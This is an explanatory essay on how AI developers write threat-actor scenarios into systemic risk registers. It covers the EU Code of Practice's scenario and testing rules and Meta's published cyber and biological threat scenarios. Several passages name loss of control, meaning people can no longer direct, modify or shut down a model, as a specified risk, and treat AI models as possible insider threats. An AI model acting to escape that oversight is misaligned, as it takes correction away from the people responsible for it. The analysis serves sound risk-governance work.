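# Threat-actor scenarios as entries in AI systemic risk assessment

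## What a scenario entry in a risk register is

A risk register is a maintained list of the risks an organisation has identified, with an assessment, an owner and a treatment for each. Banks, hospitals, engineering firms and governments keep them. Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence now need something similar. The models behind products like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can write software, explain laboratory science and carry out long tasks on a computer, and some people with access to them may want to do harm. Before releasing such a model, a company has to decide which harms to prepare for and how to record them.

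A threat-actor scenario is one way to write an entry in a risk register. It describes who might misuse the model, how that misuse could lead to harm, and what the harm would be. A company could instead list the model's capabilities or broad kinds of harm. The choice affects what the company tests and what it overlooks.

### What a register is for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a template for cybersecurity risk registers that shows what an entry normally holds. The template, in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), gives each risk one row with a short description, a category, estimates of likelihood and impact, a rating that combines the two, the planned response and its cost, an owner who answers for the risk, and a status. Organisations can add or drop columns. They can put longer material,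 such as assumptions, schedules and detailed plans, in a separate "risk detail record" so that the register stays a summary.

An entry about an AI model has to support roughly five activities. An assessor needs to judge how likely and how bad the event is, and a tester needs to design an experiment that bears on it. Somebody has to own the risk. The provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the market, needs to attach a safeguard, and a reviewer needs to tell a year later whether the risk has grown. The NIST template has columns for all of this except the test, which matters more for AI because a provider often does not know what a new model can do until someone measures it.

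Quinn and colleagues advise organisations to use common phrasing in the register's description column, with the same elements (threats, assets, methods and impacts, for example) in every scenario. They say a complete scenario covers the source of uncertainty, any conditions that make the event easier, the resources affected and the expected result. In their example, construction work cuts a fibre-optic cable that had no protective conduit, the data centre loses communications, and the organisation loses its financial systems. Nobody in this example intends harm, so a scenario entry does not need a threat actor, and threat-actor scenarios are a special case.

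### The basic terms

A threat actor is a person, group or state that deliberately tries to cause harm. Analysts describe one by skill, resources and intent, sometimes quite exactly. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025), which providers can follow to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, defines a class of attack called "non-state external threats". Such an attack involves roughly the equivalent of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, several months of work, a budget of up to €1 million for the operation, major existing attack infrastructure and no prior access to the target organisation. An assessment would treat the same people as a different actor if they had a tenth of the budget or a helper inside the organisation.

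These details belong in the entry because the risk depends only partly on the model. In a 2024 draft of its guidelines on the misuse of AI models, NIST wrote that misuse risk also depends on the motivations, resources and constraints of malicious actors and on society's defences against the harm.

The pathway is the sequence of events that leads from a model's capability to a harm, such as deaths, financial loss or a hospital that cannot treat its patients.

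Uplift is how much more an actor can do with the model than without it. The definition is awkward to apply because it requires a baseline for what the actor could do without the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body of large AI developers, found that its members used different baselines, so two companies could report quite different uplift for the same scenario. Anthropic measured against a fixed 2023 baseline in its initial assessments, before taking safeguards into account. Microsoft compared a model with whatever tools were available at the time, including models that anyone can download. A known weakness of a moving baseline is what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which successive models each add too little uplift to cross a threshold but together add a lot.

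The AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold changes as the technology advances. Samwald and colleagues add the term "systemic risk scenario" for a scenario in which such a risk might materialise.

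### One risk written four ways

Suppose a provider worries that criminals will use its model to attack hospitals. The table shows four ways to enter that worry in a register.

| Unit of entry | The risk as an entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. |
| Hazard | A model with offensive cyber abilities is open to anyone with an account. |
| Category of harm | The model contributes to serious disruption of health services. |
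| Threat-actor scenario | A criminal group of modest technical skill uses the model to shut down a hospital's network for ransom, and patients die because treatment comes too late. |

Capability entries are useful because a provider can measure a capability directly, without guessing who will use the model, and can apply one measurement to many scenarios. Samwald and colleagues list fourteen capabilities as potential sources of systemic risk, with offensive cyber capabilities at the top. The companies' own safety frameworks also use capabilities to set thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a provider commits to added safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum found a version of these thresholds at all six of its members.

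Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a paper mostly by SaferAI researchers, call capabilities sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, and treat a capability score as an input to a risk estimate. The score doesn't show who attacks, which target they choose or how the damage comes about. Two models with the same score could pose very different risks if one is open to the public and the other is available only to vetted hospitals.

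A hazard is a source of danger. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, give the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who wants to cross it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the *Queen Elizabeth*. In AI, the hazard and the capability are often nearly the same. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, deliberately classes model capabilities as hazards because the same ability can be used for medicine or for a weapon. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, Chin's hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin concedes that the line between a hazard and other sources of risk is partly subjective.

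A category of harm, unlike a scenario, starts with the harm and leaves the actor and method open. Samwald and colleagues start from five overlapping types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Such a broad category covers actors and methods that nobody has thought of, but it is much less useful to a tester, who cannot run an experiment on "public health", and it gives a risk owner little to act on.

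The scenario is the only one of the four that a critic can dispute point by point. A critic could ask whether a group of modest skill would get that far, which step the model makes easier, or whether the hospital could carry on with paper records. The scenario also determines how strong the test must be, because Samwald and colleagues require evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the misuse actors in the relevant scenario. An entry about a lone amateur therefore calls for a different test of the same model than an entry about a well-funded group.

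The units can also depend on one another. In a passage the Forum quotes, Meta defines its thresholds as capabilities "essential to enabling the realization of a threat scenario". Under that definition, a threshold can't be set until someone has written the scenario.

### Risk as a set of triplets

The case for the scenario as the natural unit goes back to Kaplan and Garrick, two engineering consultants who wrote soon after a fierce public argument over the safety of nuclear reactors. They proposed that a risk analysis consists of the answers to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each line of the analysis is then a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of its damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of lines:

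R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios (*s*), probabilities (*p*) and consequences (*x*) already looks like a register when set out as a table, with a description, a likelihood and an impact in every row. Other units leave out parts of that row. A hazard, which Kaplan and Garrick define as the set of pairs ⟨sᵢ, xᵢ⟩, leaves out the probabilities. A category of harm supplies only the kind of damage that *x* would measure, and a capability supplies only one ingredient of *s*. An assessor who starts from either has to write a scenario before assigning a probability, since a probability has to be the probability of some event. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which includes a *p* and an *x* but no explicit *s*.

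Kaplan and Garrick also objected to the common formula "probability times consequence". In an invented example, a register has three entries that cannot overlap. The first has a 10% chance of causing €1 million of damage in a year, the second a 1% chance of €10 million, and the third a 0.1% chance of €100 million. Multiplication gives €100,000 for each, so the three risks look identical, though hardly anyone would prepare for them in the same way. Kaplan and Garrick instead order the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities from the worst one downwards. The chance of losing at least €100 million is 0.1%, of losing at least €10 million 1.1%, and of losing at least €1 million 11.1%. Plotting these points gives a "risk curve", which shows the rare disaster that an average would hide.

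An analyst can assign probabilities without records of past events. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, and they argue that probability is what an analyst needs when data are scarce. This suits AI, where most of the worst scenarios have never happened, but it also means that the number in the likelihood column may be only an informed opinion. To represent such uncertainty, they replaced the single curve with a family of curves.

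Each scenario on the list is a category of events. "Pipe break", in their example, covers breaks of many sizes, each with slightly different damage, and the analyst has to define the categories so that no event falls into two of them. The hospital entry likewise covers many possible gangs, hospitals and methods. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, distinguish the "reference" scenario, which represents a set of likely accidents, from the worst physically possible case and the worst believable case. A register of AI risks could use any of the three, and readers will misjudge an entry if they do not know which one it describes.

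TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a current textbook chapter, still presents the triplet almost unchanged, including the extra line for "everything else" that Kaplan and Garrick offered to critics who said that no list of scenarios is ever complete. The triplet fits misuse less well than it fits reactors. Unlike a reactor pipe, a criminal may respond to a safeguard by trying another route, so a new safeguard can change the probabilities of several entries at once.

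### Threat modelling, risk modelling and the register

Threat modelling is the study of how an adversary might cause harm. Risk modelling is broader. It specifies the pathways by which a risk might materialise, often with estimates of likelihood and severity, and need not assume that anyone intends harm. Many people use the two terms interchangeably, but Samwald and colleagues chose "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Chin defends the distinction by arguing that some AI risks have no clear threat actor, and Touzet and colleagues treat threat modelling as a sub-category of risk modelling. The distinction is looser in practice, as the Frontier Model Forum defines threat modelling in terms of threat actors but includes in its description of the process capabilities that might "inadvertently lead to harm".

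The wording affects which events fit in a register. If the template requires a threat actor for every entry, there is no obvious place for an event in which people lose the ability to direct or shut down a model that nobody set out to misuse. Samwald and colleagues list loss of control as one of the four systemic risks that every provider following the Code must consider, along with CBRN attacks or accidents, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

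A register also differs from a risk model in that it lists scenarios and tracks what the organisation is doing about each, while a risk model breaks a scenario into steps to estimate its risk. For the hospital entry, a model would set out the steps between the gang's first use of the AI system and the first death, estimate the chance of success at each step with and without the system, and combine the results with an estimate of how many gangs would try. The register might include only the outcome, perhaps as a single word such as "moderate". Touzet and colleagues want scenarios and estimates to be used together, because estimates alone give a patchy picture of the risk and people cannot settle trade-offs using only scenarios. In December 2025 they found that published AI scenarios tended to stay within one domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually did not cover the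 whole chain from hazard to harm.

Supporters of scenario entries expect them to be concrete and testable. An entry with an actor, a pathway and a harm gives its owner something definite to prevent, and people can check at least some of the steps by experiment. Scenario entries also have three suspected drawbacks. The first is that the number of possible entries multiplies quickly. Six kinds of actor, five pathways and four harms already make 120 combinations. The second is that any list short enough to use is a selection, which may be arbitrary, reflecting what its writers happened to know about or found easy to test. The third is that some harms may match none of the scenarios, so nobody owns them.

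## The EU Code of Practice and its requirement for risk scenarios

Since 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that develop the most advanced AI models to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of those models. One way to comply is to follow the Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. The Code's safety and security chapter, which contains the requirement for risk scenarios, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, while its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models.

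Samwald and colleagues spent nine months drafting the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. In an accompanying statement, the chairs of the drafting groups wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the chapter. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the chairs warned that hundreds of models might pass that mark within a few years. They wanted the Commission to confine the duties to frontier models.

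Providers can decline to sign the Code and show compliance in another way. However, the Code also informs the Commission's assessment of the approaches that these non-signatories take, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the research organisation GovAI.

### From identification to acceptance

Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out its criteria and procedures for all its models. Before placing each model on the market, it must also complete a full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

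To identify systemic risks under Measure 2.1, the provider compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model, considers their nature and sources, and keeps those that are systemic. It must also include four "specified" systemic risks, regardless of what it finds. CBRN risk covers both attacks and accidents, including cases where a model significantly lowers the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increases the impact they could achieve. The definition of cyber offence applies the same two criteria to large-scale, sophisticated attacks. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Only the definitions of CBRN risk and cyber offence mention malicious actors. Under Measure 2.2, the provider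 must then write scenarios for every risk on the list.

To analyse a risk, the provider gathers general information about it, tests the model, maps the pathways to harm, estimates probability and severity, and continues monitoring after release. The estimate can be a number, a cell in a matrix or a verbal rating.

Providers then decide whether risks are acceptable mainly by using capability tiers rather than scenarios. For each of the four specified risks, the provider must define measurable tiers "in terms of model capabilities", including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It may add risk estimates or other measures. It must leave a safety margin, and it may go ahead only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

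A provider could write up the ransom attack on a hospital as a scenario under cyber offence, model it step by step, and test the AI system on the steps it might make easier. But the tier that determines whether the provider may release the model would probably describe what the model can do, without mentioning hospitals or gangs. Under the Code, providers therefore use scenarios to understand a risk and capabilities to decide whether to release the model, and they must justify the connection between the two.

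### A rule of one sentence

Measure 2.2 is a single sentence that requires signatories to develop, for each identified systemic risk, "appropriate systemic risk scenarios, including regarding the number and level of detail".

The glossary of the European Commission's chapter narrows this only slightly. It defines a systemic risk scenario as one in which such a risk might materialise, but does not define "scenario" itself. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the methods that providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk accept as the best at a given time. Perhaps 5 to 15 companies are in scope, so a few of them could set the standard for the rest through their own practices.

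The word "necessary" gives a reviewer some basis for judging a provider's list of scenarios. Under the Code, the purpose of identification includes making the later analysis and the decision on acceptance easier. A provider could defend a short list by arguing that more scenarios would not have changed either of them, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could respond with a scenario that would have changed one. But they would have to argue this case by case, and a provider can't know in advance whether six scenarios are enough.

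Neither the sentence nor the glossary requires a scenario to include an actor, a pathway or a harm. Under the definition, "Criminals misuse the model for cyberattacks" would count as a scenario, and so would a thirty-page account of one gang's campaign. All three elements appear elsewhere in the chapter. Risk modelling is by definition a process for specifying pathways, the estimate has to cover the severity of harm, and the list of possible sources of systemic risk includes "the potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors". A careful provider would probably have recorded an actor, a pathway and a harm by the end of its analysis, but not necessarily in one entry or in a form comparable with another company's.

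The rules for serious incidents are much more exact. After such an incident, a signatory has to report the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the model's part in it, whether or not anybody intended harm. The chapter prescribes no fields for describing an event that might happen, so a reviewer who wants to know whether the company foresaw an incident may have only a vague sentence to compare with a detailed report. This makes it harder to learn from incidents.

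The loose wording is reasonable in some respects. A compulsory actor field would exclude loss-of-control scenarios that have no threat actor. Fixed targets can also encourage companies to meet the wording of a requirement while neglecting its purpose, and the drafters had already removed numerical performance indicators from several measures because companies could game them. But the drafters could have required every scenario to include a pathway and a harm, and to name an actor wherever there is one. This would have added little work for providers, who need this information for the analysis anyway.

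The other columns of a risk register are also spread across the chapter. Likelihood and impact appear in the risk estimate, treatment in the safety and security mitigations, and ownership in the rules on responsibility. Those rules assign owners to business activities such as research or a product, so a single scenario need not have an owner. Signatories can keep records of their decisions in different places, as long as they can compile them when the AI Office asks.

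### Modelling and testing

Under Measure 3.3, risk modelling must use at least state-of-the-art methods and must "build on" the scenarios. Any such method is allowed, including the one developed by the research group SaferAI. Whatever the method, a model of an attack on a hospital reveals little about an attack on a water company, and nobody will model the second attack unless someone has written that scenario or a similar one. Measure 3.2 partly makes up for this by requiring open-ended testing. Evaluators must look for unexpected behaviour as well as test what the scenarios predict, and their findings can lead to new scenarios.

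The scenarios also affect how thoroughly evaluators must elicit the model's capabilities. Elicitation means getting a model to show everything it can do, for instance by giving it tools, more computing time or further training. Without it, a test may measure how reluctant a model is to help rather than how much it could help. Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation to be at least state of the art in every case and to match that of the misuse actors in the scenario.

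Together, these two requirements mean that a scenario can raise the standard of a test but can't lower it. Evaluators might have to try extra techniques to match a skilled and patient group, but they still can't run a weak test if the entry describes a lone amateur. If the scenario names no actor, only the general standard applies. A provider that wants to save effort therefore has some reason to describe weak actors or leave them out, although the general standard limits how much effort this would save.

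### Reduced duties for similar models

The number and detail of scenarios matter most when a provider wants to release a model that resembles an earlier one. Under the European Commission's chapter, if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" for a given risk, the provider doesn't need an independent external evaluation of that risk before release. Nor does it have to give outside evaluators free access to the model for that risk afterwards. If the new model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office and may not have to publish a summary.

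Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions for this. The provider must not reasonably foresee any "materially different" risk scenario compared with the reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. There must also be no reasonable grounds, including known differences in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations, to expect a material increase in risk.

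The condition on scenarios gives providers an incentive to write few scenarios, or broad ones. Suppose a provider has a single cyber scenario, in which malicious actors use the model to disrupt essential services. Almost any future attack fits that description, so the provider can say of almost any new model that it foresees nothing materially different. A more careful competitor with twelve detailed scenarios, each with its own actor, target and route, is more likely to lose the exemption, because a new model could depart from any of them.

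Vague scenarios hardly help a new flagship model, because it will normally beat its predecessor on the benchmarks and so fail the benchmark condition whatever its scenarios look like. The incentive to write them is stronger for models that score about the same as an older one but are deployed in a different way. Suppose a company builds an existing model into software that hospitals use to run their networks. The model's scores, capabilities, propensities and safety mitigations stay the same. Its affordances, the Code's term for things such as the tools and systems it can use, have changed, but the condition on known differences does not list affordances. A detailed hospital scenario would show that the route to harm is new, but one as vague as "malicious actors disrupt essential services" would not.

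Other provisions limit the abuse. The catch-all about "other reasonable grounds" should cover the hospital software if the company is honest about it. A company that claims the exemption must justify each condition in its report to the AI Office. A list too thin to support state-of-the-art modelling would probably not count as "appropriate". The recitals also say that people should interpret the measures in light of their aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

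Two gaps remain. The appendix requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" when a provider compares scores and known differences, but not when it compares scenarios, which is the most subjective of the three comparisons. A reference model may also have been on the market before the chapter came out, and so may never have had any scenarios under Measure 2.2. The provider would then have to write the baseline itself, long after the model's release and with an interest in the result.

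### The thief and the misuser

The chapter is specific about attackers who want to steal the model. Measure 6.1 requires signatories to define a "Security Goal" that specifies the threat actors their security must withstand. These must include insiders, a group that covers AI models as well as employees, and "non-state external threats", which the glossary describes as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The chapter has no comparable definition for people who open an account and use the model to harm someone else.

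When a scenario specifies the attacker exactly, a reviewer can ask whether the company's defences would hold, and could hire a team with roughly the attacker's budget to find out. A misuse scenario about "a criminal group of modest skill" is much harder to check. One company might imagine trained programmers and another teenagers, and both could truthfully report that their model gives such a group little uplift.

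One definition of a thief can serve every provider because they all have the same kind of asset to protect. No single definition of a misuser would work, since the people who might misuse a model differ from risk to risk. An attacker who is typical for ransomware would be an odd choice for a biological weapon or an election campaign. The drafters could still have required each scenario to state the same things that they fixed for the thief. The hospital entry might then specify three people with ordinary IT training, two months, €20,000 and no contact inside the hospital. Another company that disagreed could then identify which of those figures it disputed.

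### What the third draft required

Scenarios entered the Code late, in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published that March. The wording in that draft was considerably more specific than in the final text.

| Subject | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scenarios | At least one for each selected risk | An "appropriate" number for each identified risk |
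| Required contents | Pathways to harm and sources of the risk | None |
| Conduct to consider | Foreseeable uses and misuses, whether negligent, reckless or wilful | Not mentioned in the rule |
| Scenarios and risk tiers | Providers could define tiers by harmful scenarios, and had to explain how each tier related to a harmful outcome | Providers define tiers by capabilities and may add other measures |
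| Strength of testing | State of the art but proportionate, matched to what misuse actors could realistically achieve | At least state of the art, and at least equal to the misuse actors |
| Models with reduced duties | Models derived directly from a safe one, with no "new or different" scenario | Any sufficiently similar model, with no "materially different" scenario |

Even the third draft did not require scenarios to name an actor. It came fairly close, since a provider that considers wilful misuse and then sets out a pathway will usually have to say who takes the first step. It also defined a pathway as a series of connected events, conditions or factors that lead to the risk, and required risk estimates to draw on the scenarios. In the final text, the estimates need only take account of all the results of risk identification and analysis.

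Unlike the draft, the final text has no notes explaining the changes. Losing the minimum of one scenario may matter little, because companies could have treated it as the target. Dropping the required contents is harder to defend, because a pathway and a source are about the least a reader needs to test a scenario or disagree with it.

The final version is stricter than the draft about how strong tests must be. The draft told evaluators to find the upper limit of the model's abilities, but the drafters added that some misuse actors might not be able to elicit all of those abilities, and stressed proportionality in such cases. A provider could have used this to argue for weaker tests in scenarios with weak actors, but the final text removes most of the basis for that argument.

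The drafters loosened the rule on reduced duties for similar models in some ways and tightened it in others. When they introduced the idea, they wrote that too broad a definition of similar models "would potentially open a big loop-hole", and they asked for critical feedback. The final rule is broader, because the new model no longer has to descend from the reference model and a difference in scenarios now counts against similarity only if it is material. The drafters also added the safety margin, the six-month rule and benchmarks specific to each risk.

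Between March and July 2025, the definition of the thief became more precise, while the scenario became less so. The third draft described "well-resourced and motivated non-state-level adversaries" and referred companies to a security level on a scale by RAND, a US research organisation. The final text instead specified the thief's head-count, time and budget.

### What the AI Office and the public see

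Signatories report to the AI Office through a Model Report. Measure 7.3 requires this report to describe the results of risk identification and analysis, including the risk modelling results, the risk estimates, all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Companies must also explain their assumptions about how people will use the model. The measure does not explicitly list risk scenarios among the required contents. They should still appear, because they are a result of identification and the modelling builds on them, but a company could describe its modelling in general terms and leave the AI Office to ask for the scenarios themselves.

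The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model reaches the market, and only national security laws can justify redactions. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late. The interim report has to justify the release and describe any material changes in the risk landscape, but it doesn't have to document risk identification and analysis. People could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees any of its scenarios.

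The public sees much less, because under Measure 10.2 signatories publish only summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove whatever would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards. A detailed scenario about a biological weapon could help the people it describes, which is a good reason not to publish it. That reason applies far less to the number of scenarios, the kinds of actor they cover or how the company chose them, but the measure does not require companies to publish these either.

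### Practice up to December 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of models and request corrective measures. Hungary has proposed also placing EU safety teams inside the companies. Martino Lena thinks that access is necessary but won't be enough, because the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, which are hard to compare and still depend partly on the providers' own criteria. Providers decide what counts as safe, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and according to the paper, nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions.

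That last point is a little too strong for signatories. Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and to provide that information on request. The choice of scenarios seems to be such a decision. But the AI Office has to know what to ask for, and it needs staff to review the answer. In 2025 the chairs endorsed a proposal to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

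Signatories and the AI Office also meet in a taskforce to discuss how to apply the Code. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the third meeting covered forecasts of future capabilities and how companies should identify scenarios of harmful manipulation. Manipulation was a sensible place to start because, of the four specified risks, it is probably the one where it is least clear who the attacker is. A government, a fraudster or an advertiser could all fit the definition.

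At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways to draw on real-world usage data, which could supplement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Such data could in principle show whether the actors in a company's scenarios resemble the people who try to misuse its model. The participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company might advance its model's capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe model. The AI Office wanted companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

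Official publications have dealt more closely with topics adjacent to risk scenarios than with the scenarios themselves. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, released a collection of external studies on how to evaluate general-purpose models by computing power, generality, capability, behaviour, reach and risk. These studies mostly help determine which models pose systemic risk. A year later, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gave a legal reading of the rules on who inside a company oversees, owns, monitors and checks each risk, with priorities for implementation and a detailed checklist. It shows that a few lines of the Code can support extensive guidance. Measure 2.2 is shorter and vaguer than the rules on responsibility and would benefit from similar guidance.

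Developers' publications tend to follow the capability tiers. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that OpenAI, a signatory, outlined at the end of July 2026 how its work on safety, security and transparency lines up with the Code. The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework added a "Critical Capability Level" for harmful manipulation. According to Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind updates AI safety framework for advanced risks*, this level concerns models that could systematically influence beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts. Readers learn which ability worries the company, but they would need a scenario to learn who might use it and against whom. For companies that want a starting point, METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has released an example framework for an imaginary developer. It is drawn mainly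 from the Code, is free to copy, and includes placeholder sections that each company would have to fill in.

The most direct evidence of how the flexible wording works in practice concerns biological risk. GovAI found in October 2026 that the existing requirements leave providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate this risk to the AI Office. Providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so their evaluations are difficult to compare. GovAI also found that evaluations had concentrated on standard public release and had covered other settings, such as "trusted access" programmes for selected users, less consistently. This depends partly on which scenarios a provider writes, because one that considers only strangers with ordinary accounts will not test what a trusted user could do.

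GovAI made nine recommendations. The priorities include a standard format for reporting biological uplift, a named response for each capability threshold, and evaluations of the risks from trusted access. Providers could adopt some of the recommendations under the Code as it stands, while others would require new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. SecureBio (2026), announcing its own selection to develop biological evaluations for the AI Office, lists GovAI and SaferAI as fellow members of the consortium that won the contract to monitor CBRN risks. The contract gives GovAI a professional interest in more evaluation, but also close familiarity with the problem.

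## Meta's published list of threat scenarios

The Frontier Model Forum found in 2025 that most developers of advanced models describe exercises for working out how people might misuse them. Few publish the resulting scenarios, but Meta (2025) did in its *Frontier AI Framework*, released that February. The framework lists eight numbered threat scenarios under six catastrophic outcomes. Three of the outcomes involve cybersecurity, and three involve chemical and biological weapons. The list is the closest public example of a company risk register built from scenarios, although its entries don't include a likelihood, owner or status.

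### From outcome to capability

Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome it wants to prevent, then writes threat scenarios that describe how different actors might use a model to cause it. For each scenario, Meta identifies the "enabling capabilities" a model would need. Testers first check whether the model has those capabilities. If it does, they run further tests to see whether it could make the scenario possible.

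Other developers also start from the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes this as the typical first step in cyber threat modelling, and gives past attacks such as NotPetya as one source of ideas. Meta is more unusual in also basing its thresholds on scenarios. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) calls such thresholds "outcome-based" and distinguishes them from thresholds for capability, level of risk or computing power. Meta reasoned that capabilities change as the technology develops, while the outcomes people want to prevent stay much the same. It also wanted to avoid overstating a model's risk just because the model had a particular capability.

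An outcome must meet four criteria to be on Meta's list. It must have a plausible causal pathway, including at least one scenario that testers can simulate. Its effects must be catastrophic. They must also be immediate, or inevitable once the outcome has occurred. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that it cannot already be achieved at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of actor with existing tools.

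These criteria make the list easier to test but narrow its coverage. The list excludes serious harms that nobody knows how to simulate or that build up over years. The "net new" criterion could also remove risks from the list over time, because once earlier AI models have made an attack possible, they count as existing tools and the attack is no longer new.

### One cyber entry

The first cyber entry in Meta's 2025 framework has three parts.

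| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Outcome, "Cyber 1" | An automated attack breaks into a company-sized network from start to finish, even though the network follows best security practice. |
| Threat scenario, "TS.1.1" | AI fully automates an attack on a fully patched network with state-of-the-art security. The goal is something like a ransom or the theft of a company's most valuable intellectual property. The attack costs much less than black-market services, takes little time, or both. |
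| Example of an enabling capability | The model reliably solves complex hacking-competition challenges at the level of a professional. |

The entry does not specify a threat actor, which is surprising because Meta wrote that its scenarios distinguish between high-skill and low-skill actors and that it had considered both states and other groups. The chemical and biological entries specify actors, such as "small cells" of low or moderate skill, but none of the three cyber entries does. The reference to black-market prices suggests that Meta was thinking of people who would otherwise have to pay for such an attack, a group that could include almost anyone.

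The entry only outlines the pathway, listing some general types of technique. It doesn't indicate which of them attackers find difficult today, so a reader can't tell where the model would help an attacker.

The harm is even vaguer, because the entry gives the attacker's goals, ransom and theft, but does not specify who would suffer or how badly. Meta defines a catastrophic outcome as one with devastating effects on humanity, and a break-in at one company is much less severe than that.

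This entry covers only fully patched networks. If the hospital ran outdated software, the ransom attack would match the entry's goal but not its target. Readers can see this gap only because Meta published the entry.

### From scenario to decision

Under the 2025 rule, a model was "critical" risk if it would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Meta would then stop developing it. A model was "high" risk if it gave significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling it, and Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk. Any other model was "moderate" risk, and Meta could release it. Meta did not define significant uplift numerically and left that judgement to experts and senior managers.

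"Uniquely enable" was a demanding test because it required that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. If two companies had equally dangerous models, each could argue that without its model, attackers would use the other one.

Meta also described each scenario as an essential part of the pathway to its outcome, and concluded that if a model could not uniquely enable the scenario, nobody could use the model to cause the outcome. This is nearly true by definition for the first cyber entry, where the scenario more or less restates the outcome. It is much less convincing for the third, where the scenario is the automation of entire scams and the outcome is widespread economic damage from fraud. A model that helped thousands of fraudsters work faster could cause the same damage without fully automating any scam. Meta might still rate such a model "high", but it would be wrong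 to conclude that nobody could use the model to cause the outcome.

If a model appeared to enable a scenario, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add a corresponding scenario to the framework, and the model's rating could drop from "critical" to "high". A new entry in most risk registers adds to the recorded risk, but here it could lower a model's rating, which gave a company that wanted to continue development a reason to find more barriers.

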